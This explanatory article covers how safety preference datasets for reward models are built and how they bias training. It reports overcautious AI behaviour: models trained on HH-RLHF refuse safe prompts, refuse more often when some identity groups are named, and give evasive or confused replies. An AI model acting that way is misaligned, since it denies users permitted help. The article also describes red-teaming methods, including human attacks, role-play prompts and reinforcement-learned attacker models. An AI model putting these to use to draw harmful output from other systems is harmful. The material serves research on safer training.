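# How safety preference pairs are built from red-teaming and contrastive generation, and how each choice biases the reward model

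## What a safety preference pair is and what a reward model learns from it

A safety preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as safer. For example, a user might ask an assistant how to secretly read a partner's text messages. One response declines to help with secret monitoring, briefly explains why, and offers to talk about the reasons for the distrust. The other gives working instructions. A labeller marks the first response *chosen* and the second *rejected*. The pair usually doesn't include a score for either response, a reason for the choice, or an ideal answer.

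Developers collect such pairs by the tens of thousands because a language model fresh from pretraining only continues text, and nobody can write a function that scores every possible reply for harm. Comparing replies is more manageable. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the core intuition that both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

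The standard way to use the comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a *reward model*, typically a language model that outputs a single number, to score the chosen response in each pair above the rejected one. They then train the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In its early papers, Anthropic calls the reward model a preference model.

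The second stage depends heavily on the first. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic system whose main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Reinforcement learning then used 137,000 prompts from that dataset and 369,000 more written by a language model. The assistant wrote new responses to these prompts, and only the preference model scored them. If the preference model gives higher scores for some irrelevant trait, the assistant has many chances to learn it.

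Four decisions determine what a set of safety pairs contains. The builders first need *prompts* that carry some risk, which they get through red-teaming, where people or other models deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. They then need two *responses* to each prompt that differ in the right way. Next, they need *labels*, which can come from a person, a model acting as judge, or the way each response was produced. The last decision is *filtering and mixing*, where the builders choose which pairs to discard and how many pairs about ordinary helpfulness to include. Each decision can bias the reward model, for reasons that depend on how training uses a pair.

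### Turning comparisons into scores

Scores and labels meet in the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores and on nothing else:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

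loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The table gives a few example values. The "pull" in the last column is 1 − P, the factor that sets how strongly a pair moves the model's parameters in one training step.

| Score gap | P(chosen beats rejected) | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

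A pair has a large effect on the reward model's training when the model's ranking disagrees with the label, and almost none when the model agrees with the label by a wide margin. This is sensible when the labels are right. But a mislabeled pair trains the model toward the wrong ranking, and its effect grows as the model gets better at the real task.

Bai and colleagues compared the probabilities implied by their models' score gaps with the choices people made. The predictions were very well calibrated for a model trained only on helpfulness, and slightly under-confident for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

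But the formula doesn't account for how much better the chosen response is. Anthropic's interface let workers record the strength of a preference, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A choice between dangerous instructions and a polite refusal therefore counted as much as a choice between a rude remark and a slightly ruder one. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) also criticizes Bradley-Terry for giving the probability of a preference but not its extent. Soft labels, which replace the yes-or-no mark with a probability, recover part of this missing information.

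### DPO keeps the data and drops the reward model

Some developers don't train a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the assistant directly on the pairs instead.

The derivation starts from the second stage of RLHF. There the assistant, or *policy*, written π, earns reward for its responses but pays a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, usually a copy of itself from before this training. A constant β sets the price of drifting. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, proves that the best policy under these terms has a simple form. Take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

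π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, and Z(x) the rescaling constant. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible response. Fortunately nobody has to. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same Z(x), and it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one from the other. The loss becomes

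loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

A log-probability ratio replaces the reward and measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. Suppose β, which scales this ratio, is 0.1, and the policy has become four times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response and a quarter as likely to write the rejected one. The gap is then 0.1 × (1.39 + 1.39) = 0.28, which corresponds to a 0.57 probability that the chosen response is preferred, so the pair still contributes to the gradient.

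This algebra doesn't change the pairs, so any faults in them still affect training. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows this exactly for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of its features. For these policies, DPO is logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses, and so is fitting a reward model of the same linear form. RLHF gives developers some chance to find a fault in the reward model's scores before it reaches the assistant, while DPO trains the assistant on the pairs directly.

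### A worked example with two features

Take a reward model with only two features. Let h be 1 if the content of a response is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. Let f be 1 if the response uses the wording of a refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and 0 if it does not. The score is

r = a·h + b·f

and training has to find the weights a and b, which both start at 0. Suppose that every pair looks like the one about the partner's phone: the chosen response refuses and is harmless, the rejected response complies and is harmful. Both features are then 1 on the chosen side and 0 on the rejected side, and the score gap is a + b.

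At the start the gap is 0, so the pull is 0.5. Each weight moves by the pull times the difference in its feature, and that difference is 1 for both. With a step size of 1, a and b both rise to 0.5. Now the gap is 1 and the pull is 0.27, so the second step raises both weights to 0.77. The weights stay equal however long training runs, because no pair distinguishes the two features.

If training continues until a = b = 2, the model ranks every pair correctly and gives the recorded choices a probability of 0.98. It then scores the four possible kinds of response as follows.

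| Response | h | f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Useful answer, harmless | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful content behind an apology | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful content, plainly given | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model scores a refusal 2 points above an equally harmless useful answer, which corresponds to a preference probability of σ(2) = 0.88. No labeller expressed this preference, because no pair compared a refusal with a useful, harmless answer. The result in the third row is at least as bad, since harmful content that opens with an apology gets the same score as a useful, harmless answer.

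Any weights that sum to 4 fit these pairs equally well. The builders wanted a = 4 and b = 0, but a = 0 and b = 4, which is an apology detector, fits just as well. Testing the model on new pairs of the same kind would therefore not expose the problem, and training it on more of them would not fix it. Distinguishing the two solutions requires a different kind of pair, such as one with a harmless prompt on which the refusal loses.

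Refusal wording is a *shortcut feature* here, meaning a surface trait that separates chosen from rejected responses but isn't the quality the builders intended. *DynaCF* (2026) lists other common candidates, including length, formatting, a confident tone and stock phrases. The reward model learns whatever separates the two sides, which includes more than harmlessness.

### Shortcuts when the overlap is only partial

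Unlike the example, real data includes some harmless responses without an apology and some harmful ones with one. These exceptions might be enough for the reward model to learn to distinguish harmlessness from apology.

Moya and colleagues prove that in general it is not. Their theorem covers log-linear policies with small score gaps. A spurious feature generally gets some weight if it is more common on one side of the pairs than on the other. It can also get weight when it is equally common on both sides, if it varies with the size of the real difference in quality. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) stress in their plain-language account, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, that the result holds even with no wrong labels and unlimited data.

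Their experiments support this. A small neural network trained on artificial features ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly once the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy did not improve as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend hotels. In its training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with true value. Accuracy was 92% while the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The correlation in training was 0.99, far stronger than for most real shortcuts, so natural data should show effects in the same direction but not necessarily of the same size.

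Two experiments tested whether this happens with safety data by planting a shortcut in real pairs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) added the same flattering opening to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A standard reward model trained on the altered pairs lost 11.4 points of accuracy on familiar test data and 5.8 on unfamiliar data.

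The other experiment tested adding *ties* to the training data as a remedy. Ties are pairs of equally good responses that differ in surface traits, with the winner picked at random. In the two-feature model, a tie between two harmless responses that differ only in refusal wording does not change a. When b is 2, the tie lowers b by 0.38 on average, and this effect shrinks to zero as b reaches 0. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) built training pairs from safe and unsafe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and usually gave the safe response more emojis. They then tested on pairs where the safe response usually had fewer. The model ranked 59.3% of these pairs correctly when 500 randomly picked ties were added to training, and 68.4% when the added ties were the 500 on which the original model's scores differed most. Even 68.4% is poor for a task in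 which the emojis carry no information about safety.

Apologies can predict which response is preferred even when nobody planted that pattern in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns, then tested each one statistically on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In its safety portion, 89% of responses with apologetic words were chosen, and the odds of being chosen were 25.5 times as high with such words. Digits and many line breaks were associated with rejection. The researchers ran no reward model on this data, so these figures describe only the data. A model may not use a pattern just because it correlates with the labels. In the same paper, some patterns that predicted labels well had no effect on the classifiers trained on them. Some of the correlation with apologies is also legitimate, because declining is often the right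 response to a harmful request. But a reward model cannot learn from such pairs how much of the preference is due to the apology.

### Better is not the same as good

A pair also doesn't show whether the chosen response is good. This is partly because, as Zhao points out, adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A score of 3 therefore does not mean "safe", and 0 is not a threshold between safe and unsafe. When Bai and colleagues checked their preference model for gender bias, they had to compare differences between scores, because a single score has no direct meaning.

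The label is relative too. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on show, and all of them may be wrong. The question about the partner's phone could produce at least three kinds of pair:

- a refusal chosen over working instructions;
- vague instructions chosen over detailed ones;
- a refusal with useful advice chosen over a curt refusal.

The loss is calculated the same way for all three pairs. In the second, the chosen response still helps someone spy on a partner, but training raises its score relative to the other response. A pair records only relative harm, so a separate label is needed to show whether a response is harmful by itself. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. The probability they lose must then go to responses that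 no one compared.

The rejected response matters as much as the chosen one. Zhao warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn only a coarse preference for refusals or for a certain format. If the two responses are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that many of their early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They reasoned that a bare "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score on a red-team prompt. Their workers had picked the *more harmful* of two responses at each turn, which steered the conversations towards increasingly harmful behaviour. The resulting pairs contained many examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, almost no examples of a thoughtful answer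 to a harmful request.

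## Collecting attacks and comparisons from human red-teamers

The rule of picking the more harmful response came from a data collection effort that Anthropic ran between November 2021 and June 2022. The company paid people online to chat with its language models and try to get harmful responses, and each attempt produced an attack and a few preference pairs. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the attacks, and Bai and colleagues describe the preference models trained on the pairs. Anthropic released the pairs and its helpfulness comparisons as a public dataset, HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dataset has more than 1,000 citations and has been used to train more than 200 models, so any bias in these pairs has spread widely.

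### How one attack became several pairs

Before starting, a worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. Ganguli and colleagues kept the instructions loose. They asked people to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", to be creative, to avoid obvious profanity and to stay on one topic. The conversation then went through the same cycle several times:

1. The worker wrote a message to the assistant.
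2. The interface showed two possible replies.
3. The worker picked the more harmful one and recorded how strong the preference was.
4. The conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked, and the other reply dropped out of it.

The researchers asked for about four rounds, and most conversations had between one and four. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Every round produced a pair, so one attack could supply four pairs with the same opening.

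Ganguli and colleagues showed workers two replies to each message for two reasons. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two replies gave the worker two chances per message to catch a harmful one, which made the search faster. The worker's choice also served as training data, since it marked one of two replies to the same conversation as more harmful. More than two replies would also have served both purposes, but they settled on two because it made the interface simpler.

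These two purposes conflict. Someone looking for failures wants to continue from the worst reply, while a preference dataset needs examples of how a good assistant would handle the conversation. Anthropic prioritized finding failures. Bai and colleagues explain that they wanted users to be able to fully trick and exploit the models, because this suited their other work on harmfulness.

In the finished dataset, the reply that the worker picked is labeled "rejected" and the other reply is labeled "chosen", so no worker selected a "chosen" reply for its merits.

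### Who the red-teamers were

The red team had 324 members, all in the United States. Of these, 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. About 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks. Bai and colleagues had seen the same pattern early in the project, when roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. They reviewed these workers' writing and kept a "select" group for the rest of the research. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses well, and writing is easier to spot-check than labels.

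A reward model trained on this data therefore learns harm largely as a few dozen people saw it. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the most prolific or most effective workers had distorted their main results about which models are hardest to attack, and found that they had not. But this check doesn't show whether a different 50 people would have labelled the pairs the same way.

Only 115 red-team members answered a survey about their background. Roughly two thirds of them had a college degree, about twice the national share, and one of the 115 identified as Hispanic. Because Anthropic collected the attacks anonymously, the researchers could not test whether workers' backgrounds affected their attacks.

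Pay also affected the data. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some wrote one template for requesting insults and swapped words in it, producing many near-copies with little thought. Upwork freelancers earned at least $20 an hour and had less reason to do this. But Bai and colleagues collected data much faster through Mechanical Turk, which supplied about 80% of it.

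Reviewers tagged the topics of 1,000 attacks. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Self-harm, terrorism and child abuse were less common. Ganguli and colleagues had told workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for upsetting material. This was a sensible protection, but it probably left the dataset with fewer examples of the topics people least want to read about.

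Other gaps came from attacks that workers didn't think to try. Nobody asked for harmful code, although the models had learned from Python programs. Anthropic's own staff found that the assistant would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but the released data contains no such attacks. Some workers did ask about weapons and drug chemistry, where the researchers were unsure that they had the expertise to judge the answers. Workers without that expertise cannot tell a dangerous answer from a confident but useless one, so their labels teach a reward model what looks dangerous to a layperson. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialist organisations, or letting workers flag attacks that need an expert's judgement.

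### How far people agreed

Bai and colleagues didn't screen workers by the quality of their labels. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

If researchers and workers were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, 63% agreement would imply that each group was right about 76% of the time, so roughly a quarter of the labels would be wrong. If the researchers were always right, the workers would be wrong 37% of the time. Neither assumption is quite believable, but both put the error rate high enough to matter, because mislabelled pairs have the largest effect on a reward model that has otherwise learned the task.

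The 63% figure may be unreliable. The sample mixed helpfulness and red-team comparisons, so agreement about harm alone could be higher or lower. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

In a separate test of whole conversations, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks on the scale the attackers had used. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

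Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They considered the concept too complex and subjective, and relied on each worker's judgement. Bai and colleagues did send their select workers some suggestions, and workers who followed them were labelling something broader than danger or offence. One suggestion was to treat confident factual errors as harmful. Another was to ask nonsense questions, such as why machine screws matter when cooking pasta, and see whether the assistant would object.

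Workers also reported success only about 35% of the time. Many of the failed attacks must have included rounds in which both replies were more or less harmless and the worker still had to call one worse. Discarding the weakest preferences, as Anthropic did, would remove some of these pairs but not those where a worker felt strongly about a trivial difference.

### Which models wrote the replies

Bai and colleagues divide their comparisons by the kind of model that wrote the responses.

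| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online models | 22,000 | 0 |

The base model was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if it were reading sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It had no training on human preferences. With *rejection sampling*, the same kind of model usually wrote 16 candidate replies, and a preference model picked the ones to show. The online models were trained with reinforcement learning, and Anthropic replaced them about every week with versions trained on newer comparisons.

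Ganguli and colleagues instead count attacks, each a whole conversation, and report 38,961 across four types of model in three sizes. They also concentrated on one model, aiming 17,739 attacks at the largest prompted model because they needed its comparisons to train the harmlessness preference model.

About 95% of the red-team comparisons show the behaviour of one early model. Bai and colleagues scored all three batches of helpfulness data with their final preference model and found that quality rose from the base model to rejection sampling to the online models. The preference model could therefore learn finer distinctions between good answers. The harmlessness data had no such progression, even though the preference model later had to score much better assistants' replies to harmful requests.

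The 2,000 rejection-sampling comparisons might have filled part of this gap. For each one, the preference model ranked 16 replies and the worker saw the two *least* harmful. Ganguli and colleagues found rejection-sampling models the hardest to attack, but thought they seemed to stay harmless by being evasive. Many of these pairs may therefore compare one evasion with another.

### Why picking the worse reply led to evasive models

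Suppose a worker opens with a harmful request. One reply explains why the assistant won't help and offers an alternative, and the other starts to comply. The worker picks the compliant reply, and the conversation continues from it. The thoughtful refusal is recorded as the chosen response in the preference data, which is a good result for this round, but in the next round both replies come from an assistant that has already gone along with the request. The data never includes what the user would have said to the refusal or what a good assistant would have said next.

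After a few rounds of this, the typical pair compares a bad reply with either a worse one or one that doesn't engage with the request. The reply that doesn't engage wins easily because it contains nothing harmful. Bai and colleagues add that recognising a harmful request is easier to learn than being helpful.

As a result, during reinforcement learning, the assistant's scores on red-team prompts rose to the top of the range found in the harmlessness comparisons, where the preference model had few examples to learn from. Its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well within the range the comparisons covered. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness.

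They also found that preference models trained mainly on one of the two kinds of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about helpfulness would score about 50% on the helpfulness comparisons, so one that scores far below this must be favouring the replies that workers found less helpful. Training on a mixture of both largely solved this problem for the preference model.

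Collecting more data the same way wouldn't have solved the problem. If refusing counts as the least harmful behaviour, a model quickly learns to refuse and then has little left to improve. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator".

Bai and colleagues partially fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. For future datasets, they recommended having workers pick the *best* response, to move the conversation in a good direction. In early versions of the experiment, however, workers who had to provoke harmful behaviour and also pick the least harmful reply sometimes got confused and made errors, so they concluded that such a task needs clearer instructions. Having different people do the attacking and the labelling would also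 remove the conflict, but it would cost more and expose more people to unpleasant text.

Later that year, Anthropic reused the human-written red-team prompts for a different method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The paper attributes the evasiveness to the workers' labels, because workers judged only which response was more harmful and their instructions did not penalize evasive replies. It also mentions another possible cause, which is that workers were asked to choose the more harmful reply rather than the less harmful one. The two explanations are compatible, and no experiment has separated them. If the first matters more, asking for the "less harmful" response would not have helped much, because workers would still have chosen a blank refusal.

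For this later work, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful, transparent response over an evasive one when both were similarly harmless. These instructions applied only to tests that compared finished models. The preference data for the human-feedback models came from the earlier period and probably still rewarded evasion.

Even so, the new instructions seem to have changed the results. Under the old ones, the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness had looked far more harmless than the helpful-only model. Under the new ones, the gap was much smaller. The harmlessness rating of the model trained for both even fell late in training, and the researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive and that workers had begun to penalise this. The workers also now came from a different company, Surge AI, which may have affected the ratings. But the results plausibly show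 how much a "harmlessness" score depends on one sentence in the instructions.

### What the chosen responses contain

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labelled by hand a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen responses in the harmlessness portion, 4,200 in all. They did not consider whether the rejected response was worse.

| Category | What the chosen response does | Share |
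|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Avoids harm only by failing: it is nonsense, repeats the question, or doesn't understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request, or voices harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

In one unhelpful example, a user asks for a list of perverse words, and the chosen reply is just a placeholder instead of a word. In one harmful example, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. Both replies cooperate, and the less vicious one was chosen. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", because anyone who reads "chosen" as "good" will assume the worker had a good option.

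Each label records only which response in a pair is less harmful, so the 43.7% is not a count of wrong labels. The larger problem is that only about one chosen response in eight shows the behaviour the developers wanted, even by a loose standard that would accept a curt refusal on safety grounds.

Anthropic described evasive replies as canned refusals, but in pairs from the unhelpful category, the winning reply more often fails to understand the user. A reward model could easily learn from these pairs that confused replies are safe.

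The researchers labelled each response once themselves, so the percentages depend on their judgement. When they labelled 400 responses a second time, agreement was moderate (kappa 0.50). The totals were still similar, at 54 and 60 for acceptable responses and 162 and 170 for harmful ones, so the percentages are more reliable than any single label. A classifier they trained on their labels gave a similar distribution across the whole harmlessness portion, but it correctly identified only 52% of acceptable responses.

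Other datasets allow a rough comparison. The researchers applied the same categories to the harmlessness examples in a small benchmark that Anthropic staff had written by hand, and found 62% of them acceptable. BeaverTails, a larger public dataset built on Anthropic's red-team data, looks more like HH-RLHF, since its own annotators marked 45% of the preferred responses unsafe. Harmful preferred responses seem to be common whenever people compare only what a model happens to produce.

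The prompts varied as much as the responses. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted them into ten groups, including racist language, theft, privacy, drugs and violence. They called one group irrelevant, and it included questions such as whether time flows only forward. Another worker asked the assistant what it would write in alphabet soup. Replies to a prompt like this contain little harm to compare, so the label must depend on some other difference between them.

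*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined more data in less depth, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to label features of both responses in all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. About three quarters of these pairs are helpfulness comparisons, so the figures are weaker evidence about the red-team data than they may seem.

| Feature of the response | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% |
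| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% |
| Eloquent | 32.4% | 26.6% |
| Refusal | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Refusals are equally common among chosen and rejected responses, but this doesn't show that the dataset is neutral about refusing. Refusals could be chosen more often for harmful requests and rejected more often for ordinary ones, and the two effects would cancel in the total. Even if every chosen refusal belonged to the harmlessness portion, refusals would make up at most about 18% of the chosen responses there. This fits the finding that outright refusals were a minority of the chosen responses.

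The two studies agree less about harm. If 43.7% of the chosen responses in the harmlessness portion are harmful, these alone would make up about 11.6% of all chosen responses, but GPT-4 Turbo marked only 5.8% of them all as harmful. It may have been more lenient than the human readers or counted harm differently. In either case, the measured share of harmful responses depends heavily on who is labelling.

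### What models learned from the data

Revel and colleagues also tested the effect of HH-RLHF on reward models by comparing two small open ones from OpenAssistant, one trained without the dataset and one trained with it. For each model, they estimated how much a feature changed the score when the prompt and the other labelled features stayed the same. Harmless responses scored 0.85 lower in the model trained without HH-RLHF and 2.09 higher in the model trained with it. Refusals scored 0.12 lower in the first model and 0.61 higher in the second.

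The second model thus gave refusals a bonus beyond its reward for harmlessness. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.61 corresponds to a 65% chance of preferring the refusal. The bonus is a measured counterpart of the weight *b* in the two-feature example, though it is much smaller than the weight on harmlessness. The estimate relies on GPT-4 Turbo's labels and averages over all prompts, so we can't tell whether the bonus also applies to harmless requests.

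The second reward model agreed with the workers on 74% of pairs. Revel and colleagues also compared the workers' choices with GPT-4 Turbo's labels, counting only pairs where those labels favoured one side. The two matched on only 34% of the pairs that both reward models ranked against the workers, compared with 86% of the pairs that both ranked as the workers did. Many of the reward models' apparent errors may therefore be bad labels from the workers. This is suggestive at best, because models can share a bias.

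Chehbouni and colleagues trained assistants on three versions of the dataset: the helpfulness portion alone (118,263 pairs), the full dataset (160,800), and a filtered version (154,076) without any pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses and then applied DPO. They tested the models on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that can look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones, and counted refusals by searching the responses for stock phrases.

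| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
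| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmlessness data raised refusals of unsafe prompts from almost nothing to between 44% and 63%. But all three models also began to refuse safe prompts, often with responses that expressed confusion. Given a question about the process for terminating a contract, Pythia trained on the full data produced an apology and a statement that it didn't understand, while the version trained only on the helpfulness data produced an answer. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness portion.

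Much of the field has treated this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that about half mention such a trade-off or "alignment tax". They argue that papers often present it as unavoidable when poor data may be partly responsible. They have a good point about safe prompts, since a model can refuse to help a burglar and still understand contract law.

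The researchers also used the three datasets to test for bias against particular groups. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpfulness prompts. A model could therefore learn to associate some groups with requests it should refuse. The researchers took 25 safe XSTest prompts about discrimination and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn, keeping the rest of the wording the same. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", but only 30% when it was "young" and 20% when it was "older".

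The researchers used the filtered dataset to test whether the identity terms in the training data caused this. GPT-2 trained on it refused less often for almost every term, which supports the explanation, particularly as the filter removed only about 4% of the pairs. But the filtered models also refused *unsafe* prompts less often, so part of the drop reflects a weaker tendency to refuse anything. For Pythia, filtering didn't reduce refusals of safe prompts on XSTest. The researchers did not offer the filtered dataset as an improvement, and these results would not justify using it as one.

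How far this extends to other systems is uncertain. Chehbouni and colleagues chose small, old models with no extensive safety training so that they could trace any new safety behaviour to this dataset. Larger models may more easily distinguish a mention of a group from an attack on it. The study's models were also trained to imitate the chosen responses, and a model that copies thousands of confused replies will sound confused even if it learns nothing from the preference comparisons. The refusals therefore show how the whole dataset can affect an assistant, but not how much of that effect would come through a reward model.

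## Generating red-team prompts automatically

Human red-teamers work slowly, and a small group's habits can dominate what they produce. Automated red-teaming gives the writing to a language model instead. Most methods repeat the same loop:

1. An *attacker* model writes candidate prompts.
2. The *target* model answers them.
3. A *grader*, usually a safety classifier or another language model, decides which answers are harmful.
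4. The developers keep the prompts that worked, often using them as examples or training data for the next batch, and discard the rest.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the grader counts as successful. Researchers first built this loop to find failures, but it also supplies prompts for preference pairs, and often the rejected responses too, since each successful prompt comes with a harmful answer.

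### Diverse prompts or difficult ones

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran the loop against a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They also used Gopher to generate the attacks. As the grader, they used a smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive replies on conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. They compared four ways of producing questions.

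| Method | How the attacker works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Continues a list headed "List of questions to ask someone" | 3.7% of replies offensive, or 18,444 from half a million questions |
| Few-shot | Continues the list after five earlier questions, favouring successful ones | More offensive replies, similar diversity |
| Supervised | Trains on the successful zero-shot questions | About as many offensive replies as few-shot, less diversity |
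| Reinforcement learning | Earns reward when the reply is offensive | Over 40% of replies offensive at the most aggressive setting |

The few-shot method strongly favoured successful questions. It picked examples with probability proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the grader's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to serve as an example as one with r = 0.1.

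With reinforcement learning at the most aggressive setting, 78% of the generated questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot tended to give offensive replies when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. Thousands of pairs built from these questions would teach a reward model little about any other subject. As in RLHF, a penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this repetition. With a slightly stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and diverse as those written by the paid adversaries.

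The automated questions also exposed different failures. The human questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the zero-shot questions and at most 19% for those from reinforcement learning. Innocent questions with offensive replies are useful in a preference dataset because the prompt's wording doesn't reveal that a reply may be harmful. But the researchers cut off each text after its first question mark and discarded any without one, so their dataset contains no commands, stories or long requests.

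### Spreading prompts over a list of harms

An attacker model that isn't assigned topics writes mostly about common ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this with HARM, a system that starts from a taxonomy of harms. They chose eight broad risk categories and, mostly with GPT-4's help, divided them into 71 axes, 274 buckets and 2,255 descriptors. One path runs from "harm and safety" through "self-harm" and "risky behaviors" to "gambling addiction". GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote questions for sampled descriptors in six styles, including role play, false premises and moral dilemmas. The program adjusted its sampling to cover the descriptors evenly and produced 128,766 questions.

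The HARM paper compared its set of about 10,000 self-harm questions with the 148 in the BeaverTails dataset. Most of the BeaverTails questions concerned a few behaviours, such as suicide, and almost none concerned emotional harm. HARM's questions were spread across the whole self-harm branch of its taxonomy.

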